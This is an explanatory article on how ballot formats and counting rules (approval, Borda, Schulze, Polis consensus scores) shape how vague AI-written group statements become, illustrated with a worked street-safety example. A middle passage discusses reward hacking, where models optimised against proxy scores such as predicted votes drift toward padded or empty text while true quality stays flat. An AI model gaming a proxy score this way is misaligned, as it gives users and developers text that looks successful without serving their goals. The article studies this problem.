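# Approval, ranked and rating ballots for statements written by AI, and how each affects vagueness

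## How people vote on statements written by a language model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can read what members of a group have written about an issue and draft statements on the group's behalf. The members then vote on the drafts. Researchers have tried versions of this with British adults on questions such as the voting age, with US residents on abortion, and with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A candidate statement is any text that people may vote on, and the generator is the model that writes it, together with its prompt or training.

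The winning statement depends partly on how the organisers collect and count the votes. The same group, with the same opinions, can choose either a statement that everyone accepts but that is too vague to act on, or a concrete proposal that some members dislike.

"Streets should be safe for everyone" is vague because it commits its supporters to so little that people who disagree about what to do can all accept it. "The speed limit should be 20 mph on all residential streets" is specific because it names an action and a number that some participants could reject. A statement's length doesn't determine how vague it is. "Close Mill Lane to cars" is short and quite specific, while three paragraphs on balancing the needs of all road users may not commit their supporters to anything.

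Vague statements can be useful, and a vague winner is a failure only when the group needed something it could act on. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that began with separate dialogues for each side. These revealed shared values as broad as peace, equality and human life. The values settled no dispute, but the organisers say they helped make a joint dialogue possible.

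### From opinions to a winning text

People first write down their own opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, put participants in groups of about five and gave each person five minutes to write. The answers averaged 65 words. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, asked for much more. Their 100 US residents answered several open questions about abortion and took a median of 26 minutes to complete the survey. This difference probably affects how vague the generated statements are. A 65-word answer on road safety may show that someone worries about speeding but not which speed limit she would accept. A statement generated from that answer alone must either include a limit she might not accept or leave the limit out.

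Next, the generator turns the opinions into candidate statements. Developers can train a model to do this or prompt a general-purpose one, as Konya's team did. The team selected participants' statements that people on the different sides agreed with, then prompted a GPT-4 model to merge duplicates and express each idea well while keeping the participants' own words. Local language experts and representatives of every side reviewed the results before anyone voted on them.

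A language model can easily write more drafts than anybody wants to read, so some systems use predicted ballots, in which a model estimates how each participant would vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of voting in the Habermas Machine, the mediation system that Tessler's team built. In each of four rounds, the generator writes 16 drafts, a model ranks them on behalf of each member, and one draft advances. The members themselves then rank the four remaining drafts, so they vote on only 4 of the 64.

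Fish and colleagues tested such estimates by having participants rate five example statements from 0 to 6, then hiding one rating at a time and having a model predict it. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. The model correctly ordered 86.7% of the pairs of ratings that differed, and its mistakes were concentrated in pairs only one step apart. This accuracy is respectable for discarding bad drafts but less reassuring when the last two drafts are close. Konya's team let software fill in missing votes during the early dialogue, when nobody could read everything, but allowed no inferred votes in the final ballot.

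A counting rule then turns all the ballots into a result, which is either one winning statement or a slate, meaning several statements that together represent the group. Fish and colleagues wanted a slate of five statements, while Tessler and colleagues wanted a single statement.

The winning statement need not be final. In the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, participants critiqued the winning statement, the generator wrote new drafts based on their critiques, and the group voted again. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a looser process in which each user has an AI agent that writes an opinion, proposes statements and ranks them. Users who disagree can edit their agent's writing or rankings at any time. Revision can make a statement more or less vague, since one critic may ask for a number and another may ask the drafter to remove it.

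### Two routes from the ballot to vagueness

When people vote on a fixed list of drafts, the ballot format can affect how vague the winner is, because it determines how much of what voters think gets counted. A statement that everybody finds tolerable may do well if the ballot records only who can accept it, but badly if it also records who is enthusiastic. If every draft amounts to "streets should be safe", however, the winner will too under any ballot format.

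The ballot also affects how statements are drafted. Developers who want a language model to write successful statements measure success by votes, so the type of ballot determines what counts as success.

Developers can use people's ballots to train a system toward the kind of statement those people favor. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine project trained its vote-predicting model on participants' rankings, and its generator on statements that participants had rated as high in quality.

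Prompting takes fewer resources. Fish and colleagues instructed their model to maximise the minimum agreement within a group and to avoid anything with which a member fundamentally disagreed. Taken literally, this comes close to telling the model to delete whatever makes a statement specific. The detail probably survived because the researchers gave the model clusters of like-minded people, and four of the five statements on the resulting slate took a clear position for or against abortion rights. They also scored several drafts with predicted ratings and kept the highest-scoring one. A later paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), includes a prompt that instead tells the model to write "a single, clear stance" with a very high level of detail, and the procedure enforces a minimum length.

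Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Votes may be a fair guide to the quality of statements that weren't written to win votes, but a worse one when developers have tuned the language model to win them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how this happens in language models, defines when a stand-in score, the one developers can measure, is misspecified. It is misspecified whenever it ranks texts differently from how they would rank on what the developers actually want. Suppose a council wants instructions for its traffic engineers. The 20 mph sentence then deserves to rank above "streets should be safe for everyone", and a ballot score that reverses the two is misspecified. For a council that wants a motto, the same score might be sound. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's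 more general point that optimisation targets, training data and aggregation methods each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

The gap between the two scores can grow wide. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, researchers trained a model on a stand-in score based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the smoothed stand-in score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The problem can also arise without training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which it appeared when a system generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Filtering drafts by predicted ballots is the same operation. Neither result concerns voting or shows that optimisation produces vagueness.

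In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had 44 students write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, with a $50 bonus for the proposals that drew the most support. A model estimated support by predicting how 90 people would react, based on interviews with them. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only how the predicted support changed. Average predicted support rose from around 50% to between 70% and 75% in both conditions. A student who saw only the numbers described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" of the statement. Another, who could listen to the reasons, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

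Those remarks are what Goodhart's law would predict, and they describe opposite techniques, padding and omission. But specificity scores were almost the same in the two conditions, 1.57 out of 3 without the reasons and 1.68 with them, a difference well within chance. Since every student was aiming for predicted support, the comparison cannot isolate how that aim affected the texts. Tessler and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. They designed their system to maximise endorsement, and outside raters still judged its statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. Writing for votes creates a pressure towards vagueness, and organisers have to measure how much it affects their generator.

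### Question, ballot format and counting rule

Saying that a group "voted for" a statement leaves out three choices the organisers made: the question, the ballot format and the counting rule. Each can help or hurt a vague statement independently of the other two.

The question is the wording people respond to. Tessler and colleagues asked participants how strongly they endorsed each statement, and separately how good its argument was regardless of their own opinion. Fish and colleagues asked "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" A cyclist who wants 20 mph limits everywhere could completely agree with the vague statement that streets should be safe for everyone, and so give it the top rating on a seven-point scale, but give it a low rating on the same scale when asked how well it captures her viewpoint.

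The ballot format is the form in which she records her judgement:

- On an approval ballot she marks every statement that she accepts. Her approval threshold is the level of support above which a statement gets the mark.
- On a ranked ballot she puts the statements in order from best to worst, without saying by how much she prefers one to the next.
- On a rating ballot, also called a cardinal ballot, she gives each statement a level on a scale.
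- On a points ballot she divides a fixed budget of points among the statements.

The formats differ mainly in how they treat intensity, which is how strongly a person supports or opposes a statement, rather than where she ranks it.

The counting rule comes last, and organisers can change it without altering a single ballot. In the final vote that Konya and colleagues ran, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale and also ranked the statements. The team counted these ballots in three ways:

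- Max-min agreement uses the ratings. The team worked out what share of each side had chosen "agree" or "strongly agree", and the lowest of those shares became the statement's score.
- The Dowdall score uses the rankings. A first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on, and the team averaged the scores across the sides so that a larger delegation gained no extra weight.
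- Instant runoff also uses the rankings. The team removed the statement with the fewest first places, looked again at who was now first on each ballot, and repeated this, again giving each side equal weight.

For max-min agreement, people filled in a rating ballot, but the count treated "agree" and "strongly agree" alike, as if both were simply approval. This discarded what the ballot had recorded about how strongly people agreed. An organiser who looked only at the ballot would have missed this.

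All five joint demands to world leaders reached at least 90% agreement on every side, so the agreement votes barely separated them. The rankings did separate them. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" came first on every side, ahead of gentler items such as the recognition of both sides' trauma. That demand was both specific and the most urgent on the list, and the team presents the project as a case study without controlled comparisons, so we can't tell from this result whether ranking rewards specific statements.

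The Habermas Machine counts ranked ballots with the Schulze method. Chooi and colleagues object that this method lets a slight majority override a minority. They would count the same kind of rankings with a rule that gives minorities veto power in proportion to their size.

### The running example

A small invented election illustrates all the ballot formats. Nine people in three camps rate four candidate statements on street safety from 0 to 6, with higher numbers meaning stronger support. Everyone in a camp votes the same way.

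| Candidate statement | Camp A (4 people) | Camp B (3 people) | Camp C (2 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V**: "Streets should be safe for everyone" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **M**: a 20 mph limit near schools | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **S**: 20 mph on all residential streets | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **N**: no new limits but more crossings | 0 | 1 | 6 |

V is the vague statement, and all three camps find it middling. The other three are specific, though M is less demanding than S. Camp A wants lower speeds everywhere, camp B would settle for lower speeds on the streets around schools, and camp C prefers crossings to speed limits of any kind.

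No camp gives two statements the same rating, so each column also gives a complete ranking, and an approval threshold turns it into an approval ballot. The example assumes that people vote honestly and that a 6 from camp A expresses as much support as a 6 from camp C, which may not hold for real voters. It also assumes that the nine people fill in their own ballots. If a model voted on camp A's behalf instead, it could plausibly rank V above M, because camp A rates M only one point higher and Fish and colleagues measured an average error of roughly one point in their predicted ratings.

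## Approval ballots and the choice of threshold

A statement's approval score is the number of people whose support for it reaches the threshold. On a real approval ballot, each voter sets her own threshold and nobody else sees it. The running example lists everyone's ratings, so a reader can apply one threshold to all nine people and count the approvals.

| Threshold | V (safe streets) | M (20 mph near schools) | S (20 mph on all residential streets) | N (more crossings) | Winner |
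|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | V and M tie |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | V |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 2 | M |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | S |

Voters hold the same opinions in every row, but the winner changes from the vague statement to the moderate one and then to the most demanding one. V drops from nine approvals to none in one step because all three camps rate it exactly 3. Real ratings would be more spread out, so the drop would be more gradual.

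Lowering the threshold below 3 removes V's lead over M, because camp C approves M at 2 and the two statements tie. V's lead depends on a threshold low enough for everyone to approve V but high enough for someone to reject M. High thresholds also have a drawback. At 5, S wins with four approvals although the other five people rate it 2 or lower.

### Why a low threshold favours inoffensive text

At a threshold of 3, camp B's rating of 5 for M counts the same as its rating of 3 for V. If camp B raised its rating of M to 6, M would still have seven approvals. A drafter can therefore raise a statement's score only by winning over people who rate it below the threshold, and often the easiest way is to delete whatever they object to.

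Adding detail to a statement can quickly lower its approval rate. Suppose, as a simple model, that each clause is acceptable to 80% of people, that their objections to different clauses are independent, and that people approve a statement only if they accept every clause. A statement with k clauses then has an approval rate of 0.8^k, which is 80% for one clause, 51% for three and 33% for five.

Objections to different clauses are rarely independent. A statement with five clauses would keep 80% approval if the same 20% of people disliked every clause, but would have no supporters if each clause put off a different 20%. A group divided into camps is closer to the first case. Camp C dislikes speed limits of any kind, so once a draft has lost camp C, adding another limit loses no more votes there. Most of the lost approval then comes from the first contentious clause.

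People may also accept a clause they dislike to get one they want, so a popular clause can help an unpopular one gain approval. A parent who cares strongly about speed limits near schools might accept a sentence on speed cameras that she would have rejected on its own.

The model also leaves out people who reject a statement for being too vague. Suppose nobody approves a statement with no concrete clauses, and each clause added satisfies half of those who still find the text too vague. The share who find it concrete enough is then 50% after one clause, 75% after two and 88% after three. Multiplying these shares by the earlier figures gives approval rates of 40%, 48% and 45% for one, two and three clauses, and 32% for five, so the two-clause draft is now the most popular. These numbers are invented, but they show that cutting detail doesn't always raise approval, because the effect depends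 on how many voters insist on substance.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguous statements win broader support. They measured ambiguity by whether readers agree on what a text allows. A language model wrote realistic cases, and a panel of simulated readers, typically 30, judged whether the text permitted each case and whether it prohibited it. A text scored high on ambiguity if the readers split evenly or if none of them could tell.

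The team applied this measure to statements the Habermas Machine wrote on eight British policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. It looked only at groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. As ambiguity increased, the share who strongly agreed fell markedly. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral together rose by about as much, and the share who disagreed changed modestly.

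An organiser who counted only "strongly agree" as approval would therefore penalise ambiguous statements heavily. One who counted "slightly agree" and above would penalise them less, losing only the approvals of people who had moved to neutral. In these data, counting everyone who didn't disagree would remove most of the penalty, but there is little sign that ambiguity wins over opponents, as the clause model would predict.

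This evidence is limited because Dong and colleagues checked their simulated readers against people on only one subject, 20 university speech policies, and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 between the two sets of scores. They did not repeat the check on the Habermas Machine's statements. The comparison is also observational. Developers had trained the Habermas Machine to write statements people would endorse, so the sample may contain few of the bluntly specific drafts that would have lost the most votes.

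### When people compare the drafts with each other

So far every voter has used the same fixed threshold. Voters may instead compare each statement with the others on the ballot, so that a bland statement looks poor beside a good one. Suppose each voter approves the statements she rates above her own average for the four. Camp A's average is 3.25, so it approves M and S but not V. Camps B and C both average 2.75, so B approves V and M, and C approves V and N. M now wins with seven approvals to V's five.

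Voters have a strategic reason to vote like this. Approving a statement changes the result only if that statement is in a close contest with another. If camp A thinks V is equally likely to be in a close contest with each of the other statements, it can add up what it would gain or lose by helping V against each one. It would lose 1 point against M and 3 against S, and gain 3 against N. The total is −1, so it should withhold approval. In general, the total is positive for any statement a voter rates above her average and negative for any she rates below it. Assuming equal chances is fairly plausible when the drafts are new and voters have no polls showing which are in the lead.

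However, relative judgement does not reliably keep vague statements from winning, because it depends on which drafts are on the ballot. If a fifth statement that everyone rates 0 is added, Camp A's average falls from 3.25 to 2.6. That is below its rating for V, the vague statement, so Camp A now approves V too, and V wins by nine to seven.

Whoever configures the generator can therefore shift people's thresholds without changing the ballot instructions. Filtering out poor drafts, as the Habermas Machine does with predicted ballots, makes this reversal less likely. But filtering doesn't stop people who judge drafts against each other from approving some when all of them are bad, so a high approval score doesn't show that the winner is good enough to adopt. An organiser who needs to know that has to ask separately.

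### The older dispute about inoffensive candidates

In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn compared approval voting with other systems in which people vote once and don't rank the candidates. They proved that approval voting is the most sincere of these systems and the most resistant to strategic voting. They also proved that it is the only one certain to choose a candidate who would beat each rival in a head-to-head vote when preferences are dichotomous, meaning that every voter sorts the candidates into two classes and is indifferent within each.

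People who read four statements on street safety will usually see more than two levels of merit. In the running example, M would win head-to-head votes against V by seven to two, S by five to four and N by seven to two, but V wins the approval vote at a threshold of 3. Camps A and B both prefer M to V, but their ballots can't record that preference once they approve both. Critics of approval voting have long objected that the same opinions can elect different candidates depending on where voters draw the line, and the table at the start of this section shows an example.

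Political scientists have also studied how voting methods affect the positions candidates take. Cox (1990), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, set out to extend the median voter theorem to a wide class of electoral systems, or to show where it stops applying. The classical theorem holds that two candidates competing along a left-right line will both move to the median voter's position.

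The argument that approval voting helps centrists starts from a race with candidates on the left, in the centre and on the right. If people have one vote each, the candidates on either side can take enough votes to defeat the centrist. Approval voting lets people support several candidates, so the centrist may get approvals from both sides.

This argument takes the list of candidates as given. Theorists who model citizens' decisions about whether to stand have reached the opposite conclusion. When voters can support several candidates, like-minded candidates can run together without splitting their side's vote. Candidates can therefore form separate clusters that are further apart than they would be if each voter had only one vote.

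Both arguments are about moderation, which is different from vagueness, so a proof that approval voting favours centrists wouldn't show that it favours platitudes. A centrist candidate has a definite position in the middle, whereas V has hardly any position. M is the closest to a centrist in the running example, and it is a specific proposal that loses to V at one threshold and beats it at the next.

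The disagreement over who gets to stand as a candidate matters for machine-written statements. If one generator writes every draft and aims for wide approval, the drafts may all take similar, moderate positions. If each participant has an agent that can propose statements, as in Habermolt, each group can propose several versions of its own demand and approve them all.

### Tolerable, fair, or my own view

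The instructions on the ballot affect where people set their thresholds. "Mark every statement you could live with" invites a lower threshold than "mark every statement you would like the council to adopt", and "mark every statement that expresses your own view" probably invites a higher one still. If the nine people took these to mean ratings of 3, 4 and 5 respectively, V would win under the first instruction, M under the second and S under the third. If the ballot says only "approve", each participant has to choose among such meanings.

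The largest recent comparison of these meanings comes from research on chatbots. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States to judge AI answers to political questions. The researchers chose 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and took ten questions on each from real Reddit posts wherever they could. They generated eight answers to every question:

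- Five were the ordinary answers of five different models.
- Two argued for one side each.
- One was a balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing paragraph that took neither.

Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each. She then rated her agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five were about the answer: it summarised the issue well, she approved of it, it was fair, it included her view, and it was biased against her view. The researchers reversed the scores for the statement about bias. The other two were that she could trust the AI and that she would use it again.

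People agreed most readily that an answer was fair or a good summary, and least readily that they could trust the AI or would use it again. Agreement with "I approve of this AI response" fell in between. Answers to all seven questions were positively correlated, and Stray and colleagues conclude that they reflect a single underlying attitude. This is roughly what we would expect if people judged each question by much the same feeling about the text but applied a different threshold to each.

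The wording of the question also affected how much readers favored texts that took their side. With each scale converted to run from 0 to 1, conservatives gave an average approval rating of 0.74 to answers that argued their case and 0.68 to balanced ones. Liberals gave 0.75 and 0.69. When readers were asked whether the answer was fair, moving from a one-sided answer to a balanced one lowered ratings by 2% or less on average.

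A balanced answer can be detailed, but it resembles a vague statement in that approving of it doesn't commit readers to any policy. The results suggest that asking readers whether a text is fair would remove most of the advantage that a text committed to one side has among that side's supporters. Asking whether they approve of the text preserves some of that advantage, and much of it on some issues. Balanced answers lost as much as 26% in approval among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant said "There is no place for school vouchers, period" when objecting to a balanced answer.

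Some participants did mark answers down for being empty, but few rejected them outright for it. Stray and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments of participants who had given an answer very low scores. For balanced answers, 18% of these comments complained that the text was generic or canned, and 20% that it was confusing, vague or otherwise hard to follow. But only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were that low, so each complaint came with less than 1% of all ratings of these answers.

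These were judgements of a chatbot's answers, and nobody was bound by the text they approved. The published figures are also average ratings, which don't show what share of people approved. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was neutral, or that half the readers strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. If approval means a rating of "agree" or higher, it would be 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

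Stray and colleagues used their scores to look for the answer with maximum equal approval. They first discarded any answer if another scored higher with one side and no lower with the other. From the remaining answers, they chose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues.

The same rule would choose V in the running example with three camps. Everyone rates V at 3, so there is no gap, and at least one camp rates each rival below V. The researchers expect the range of possible texts to be so dense that some text will have high and equal approval. A statement that all three camps rated 4 would eliminate V, but someone has to write it and put it on the ballot.

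### Polis and agreement across groups

The online platform Polis combines something close to an approval ballot with a score that also measures support across opposing groups. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants write short comments in reply to an open question and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on comments by others. The software arranges the votes in a table, reduces the table to two dimensions and sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. It can then pick out comments that divide the groups and those they agree on.

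The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for finding the shared ones. For each group, take the number of people who agreed with the comment and add 1, then divide by the number of votes plus 2. The additions give a comment with no votes a neutral value of one half, and keep a handful of early votes from producing an extreme estimate. Multiplying the results for all the groups gives the comment's score:

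score = (agrees₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agrees₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The score is the product of the groups' figures, so even a small group can give a comment a low score if most of its members disagree with it. With two groups, 75% agreement in each gives about 0.56, while 95% in one and 40% in the other gives 0.38. The Computational Democracy Project intends this to protect against a tyranny of the majority, and expects the score to favour options with 70% to 80% support in every group.

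In the running example, treat the camps as opinion groups and suppose that people agree with statements they rate 3 or higher and disagree with the rest. V scores 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4, or 0.50. M matches V in camps A and B but gets only 1/4 from camp C, so it scores 0.17. V's score is three times M's, a wider lead than its nine to seven on a plain approval count. If people agreed only with statements they rated 4 or higher, M would still score 0.17 but V would fall below 0.01, so V would lose at that threshold under the formula too.

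The organiser also has to decide whether a "pass" counts as a vote. V's rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a person who feels that way about a platitude might well pass instead of agreeing. Suppose that in a group of ten, five agree, one disagrees and four pass. The group's figure is 6/12, or 0.50, if passes count as votes, and 6/8, or 0.75, if they don't. Leaving passes out therefore greatly helps a statement that people are indifferent to. Anyone who worries about vague winners has reason to keep passes in the denominator, although that also penalises specific statements that people pass on because they don't know enough about them.

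The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it combined camps B and C, M's score would rise from 0.17 to 0.48, because camp B's approval would partly offset camp C's opposition. V would still lead with 0.71. Chooi and colleagues point out that such scores protect only groups identified in advance, so a minority scattered across several groups is not protected.

Small and colleagues give the example of Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of 65,000 residents took part in a Polis conversation in 2018. It revealed agreement on local matters such as traffic, internet access and public accountability. These are only topics, though, and residents could agree about traffic by endorsing either a vague statement or a specific plan.

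Dong and colleagues tested the suspicion about platitudes more directly in four other Polis conversations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. They scored each comment by its agreement rate, excluding passes, in whichever of the two opinion groups liked it less, a measure that closely tracks the Polis product. If Polis surfaced platitudes, more ambiguous comments should have scored higher. None of the conversations showed a stable link in that direction, whatever the minimum participation level. In the Austrian conversation on energy, more ambiguous comments tended to score lower at every level, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over the range where the link was statistically significant.

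The team excluded passes, which should if anything have helped comments that left people indifferent, so the absence of a positive link is more telling. But this result relies on simulated readers judging machine translations, and on 63 to 133 comments in each conversation. Participants also wrote all of the comments themselves, so these conversations can't rule out that a generator trained to score well on group-informed consensus would produce much vaguer statements than the people of Taiwan and Austria wrote unaided.

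## Ranked ballots and lost information about strength of support

When camps A and B approve both M and V, their approval ballots don't show that they prefer M. A ranked ballot records that preference, but not how strong any preference is. Camp A's ballot reads S, M, V, N whether it considers M almost as good as S or far worse. A ranked ballot also doesn't show which statements a voter finds acceptable. Camp C ranks M third and S fourth, but its ballots don't show whether it would accept M.

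The simplest way to add up rankings is the Borda count. On each ballot, a statement earns one point for every rival below it, so with four statements a first place is worth 3 points and a last place nothing. Organisers can also compare the statements two at a time and ask which of the pair more people rank higher. The running example gives these results:

| Statement | First places | Head-to-head votes | Borda points |
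|---|---|---|---|
| **M** (20 mph near schools) | 3 | beats V 7–2, S 5–4 and N 7–2 | 19 |
| **S** (20 mph on all residential streets) | 4 | beats N 7–2 | 15 |
| **V** (safe streets) | 0 | beats S 5–4 and N 7–2 | 14 |
| **N** (more crossings) | 2 | beats nothing | 6 |

M wins both ways, whereas in the approval vote it won outright only at a threshold of 4. Nobody ranks V first, which matters more under some counting rules than others. Plurality counts only first places, so it elects S with four votes although five people prefer M to S. Instant runoff eliminates V first and then N. Camp C's two ballots then pass to M, which beats S five to four.

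### When everyone's second choice wins

The vague statement lost because seven people preferred M, a compromise. Suppose instead that nine people form three equal camps. One wants 20 mph limits, one wants more crossings and one wants cycle lanes. Each camp ranks its own proposal first, "streets should be safe for everyone" second, and the other camps' proposals below that.

V now beats each proposal by six to three, because the two camps that didn't ask for that proposal prefer V. V also wins the Borda count with 18 points. The three proposals share the other 36, which gives them 12 each if the camps' third and fourth places are evenly spread among them.

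V is a good compromise if the camps would rate it 5 out of 6, just behind their own proposals. If they would rate it 1 and the other camps' proposals 0, they barely tolerate it. The rankings are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only rankings must give the same result, whereas rating ballots would record the difference.

Instant runoff would remove V first and leave the three proposals tied. It would remove V even if all nine people rated V at 5, so instant runoff is not a reliable remedy for vague winners.

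Organisers can recover part of the missing information by adding "adopt none of these" to the list that people rank. If V is worth only 1 out of 6 to all nine people, they may all rank it below that option. The option's position marks an approval threshold on each ballot, but the ballot still doesn't show how much more a person supports one statement than another.

### How the Schulze method counts

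Head-to-head votes don't always produce a statement that beats all the others. Suppose four people rank three drafts in the order X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and three rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by seven to two, Y beats Z by six to three, and Z beats X by five to four. The Schulze method resolves such cycles in four steps:

1. For every pair of drafts, count how many people prefer each one to the other.
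2. Look for chains of victories that lead from one draft to another. A chain's strength is the number of votes behind its narrowest victory. Keep the strongest chain in each direction.
3. Place one draft above another if its chain to that draft is stronger than the chain back.
4. Elect the draft that has no other draft above it.

The chain from X through Y to Z has victories with 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. The chain back from Z to X is a single victory with 5 votes, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, with chain strengths of 7 to 5, and wins.

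Under the Schulze method, a draft that wins all its head-to-head votes always wins, since no chain of victories leads back to it. The method therefore elects M in the running example and V in the example with three equal camps. It uses the size of each majority, but the ballots don't record how much the people in that majority care.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues used the Schulze method for every vote in the Habermas Machine. Predicted ballots reduced each batch of 16 drafts to one finalist, and the group's members then ranked the four finalists. After the members critiqued the winner, the generator wrote revised statements based on their opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. The members ranked these revisions, then chose between the first winner and the winning revision. Each question took a group about 15 minutes.

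A small language model predicts the ballots. It takes the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and outputs a score. Tessler and colleagues trained it on pairs of drafts taken from people's rankings. If two drafts have scores a and b, the predicted probability that the member prefers the first is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so a wide gap between the scores means a confident prediction. The system then converts the scores into ranks and discards the gaps, so a draft that a member would almost certainly reject may rank just one place below a draft that she would probably like.

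In a 2022 predecessor, Bakker and colleagues combined predicted support directly, with rules that ranged from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Such rules assume that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, and they reward people who exaggerate. The developers therefore had a reason to use rankings, which avoid the comparison and leave less room for exaggeration but ignore how strongly people feel.

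Tessler and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed, and found that the simulated election raised people's endorsement of the statements more than any other part they tested. The choice of counting rule can therefore shape the text considerably before anyone reads it.

More drafts may not help, however. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), Blair and Larson ran a simulated version of the method with between 1 and 50 drafts. They measured how surprising the winning statement was to a language model standing in for the member whom the statement suited least (lower is better). The average score was 15.54 with one draft, 19.61 with 20 and 15.55 with 50. Scores from a second model were similarly flat. Their drafts came from a general-purpose model and they had no human voters, so the result may not carry over to the trained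 system.

### What the Habermas Machine experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants in the UK. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all as a representative sample, but the 2,110 people whose answers trained the system were a convenience sample from a crowdsourcing platform. Tessler and colleagues later replicated their findings with a demographically representative group.

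In the main comparison, a human mediator and the machine each wrote statements for the same group. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a preference of just over 56% for the machine's statements, where 50% would mean no preference. Raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, and scored them higher for quality and fairness. The mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator.

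Statements written after the critique round got more approval than the first ones. Groups were also less divided after the process, while people who only read one another's opinions didn't converge. The machine did about as well as the human mediators at bringing groups closer together.

Tessler and colleagues measured the influence of minorities by converting each opinion and each winning statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then estimated which mixture of the members' opinions came closest to the winning statement. They divided members into two sides by whether they initially agreed or disagreed with the proposal. The minority's opinions had weight roughly in proportion to its size in the first statements, and more than a proportional weight in the statements revised after the critiques.

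Chooi and colleagues point out that this is an average across many groups, and that the Schulze method guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. The measure is also a poor guide to vagueness, because a statement that falls between two positions could get balanced weights whether it is a detailed compromise or a platitude that both sides could have written.

One of the published sessions shows how much a winning statement could commit a group to. Five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The first winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had suggested. The statement takes a side and names an actor, but leaves open what the government should do or spend. The revised statements changed only minor details.

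The ratings for clarity and informativeness are good evidence that the machine didn't write empty text in these small groups. But people can find a statement informative because it explains both sides' reasons well, even if it recommends nothing. All the experiments used the Schulze method, so they can't show whether another ballot format would have selected more specific statements from the same drafts.

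Dong and colleagues found that fewer participants agreed strongly with the more ambiguous statements. This suggests indirectly that a ranked ballot could penalise ambiguity even though it doesn't record strength of support. If a clearer statement on the same ballot kept its strong supporters, they would usually rank it above the ambiguous one. If all four finalists were equally ambiguous, the ballot would penalise none of them.

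The groups were also small. Five people may agree on a fairly detailed position even when a thousand people don't, so a system that aims for endorsement would have more reason to leave out details in a larger group.

Developers could also prompt the Habermas Machine to highlight areas of disagreement, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's objection that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas didn't make consensus the goal of deliberation. All three camps in the running example could accept "We agree on limits near schools and disagree about other streets" as accurate, and a council would learn more from it than from V.

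### Near-duplicate drafts

Language models often write several versions of the same statement. Tessler and colleagues removed only exact repeats. Two agents in *Habermolt* may well propose nearly the same statement. Duplicates can change the result under some counting rules.

Suppose the generator in the running example writes four versions of V and one each of M, S and N. If all nine people rank the four versions next to each other and in the same order, the Borda count gives the best version 41 points and M 40. V has overtaken M although nobody's opinion has changed. Each extra version adds nine points to the best version's score, because all nine people rank the extra version below it, but adds only seven points to M's score, because only seven people prefer M to V.

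Duplicates can also hurt a statement. Under plurality, two versions of S could split camp A's four votes evenly and let M win with three.

Social choice theorists call candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A counting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never helps or harms the candidates outside the group. The Schulze method has this property, which is one reason Tessler and colleagues chose it. M beats each version of V by seven to two, so it would win under the Schulze method however many versions the generator wrote.

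The guarantee no longer applies if even one voter ranks M between two versions of V, because those versions are then not clones. Chooi and colleagues cite an election in which candidates that were almost clones changed the Schulze result.

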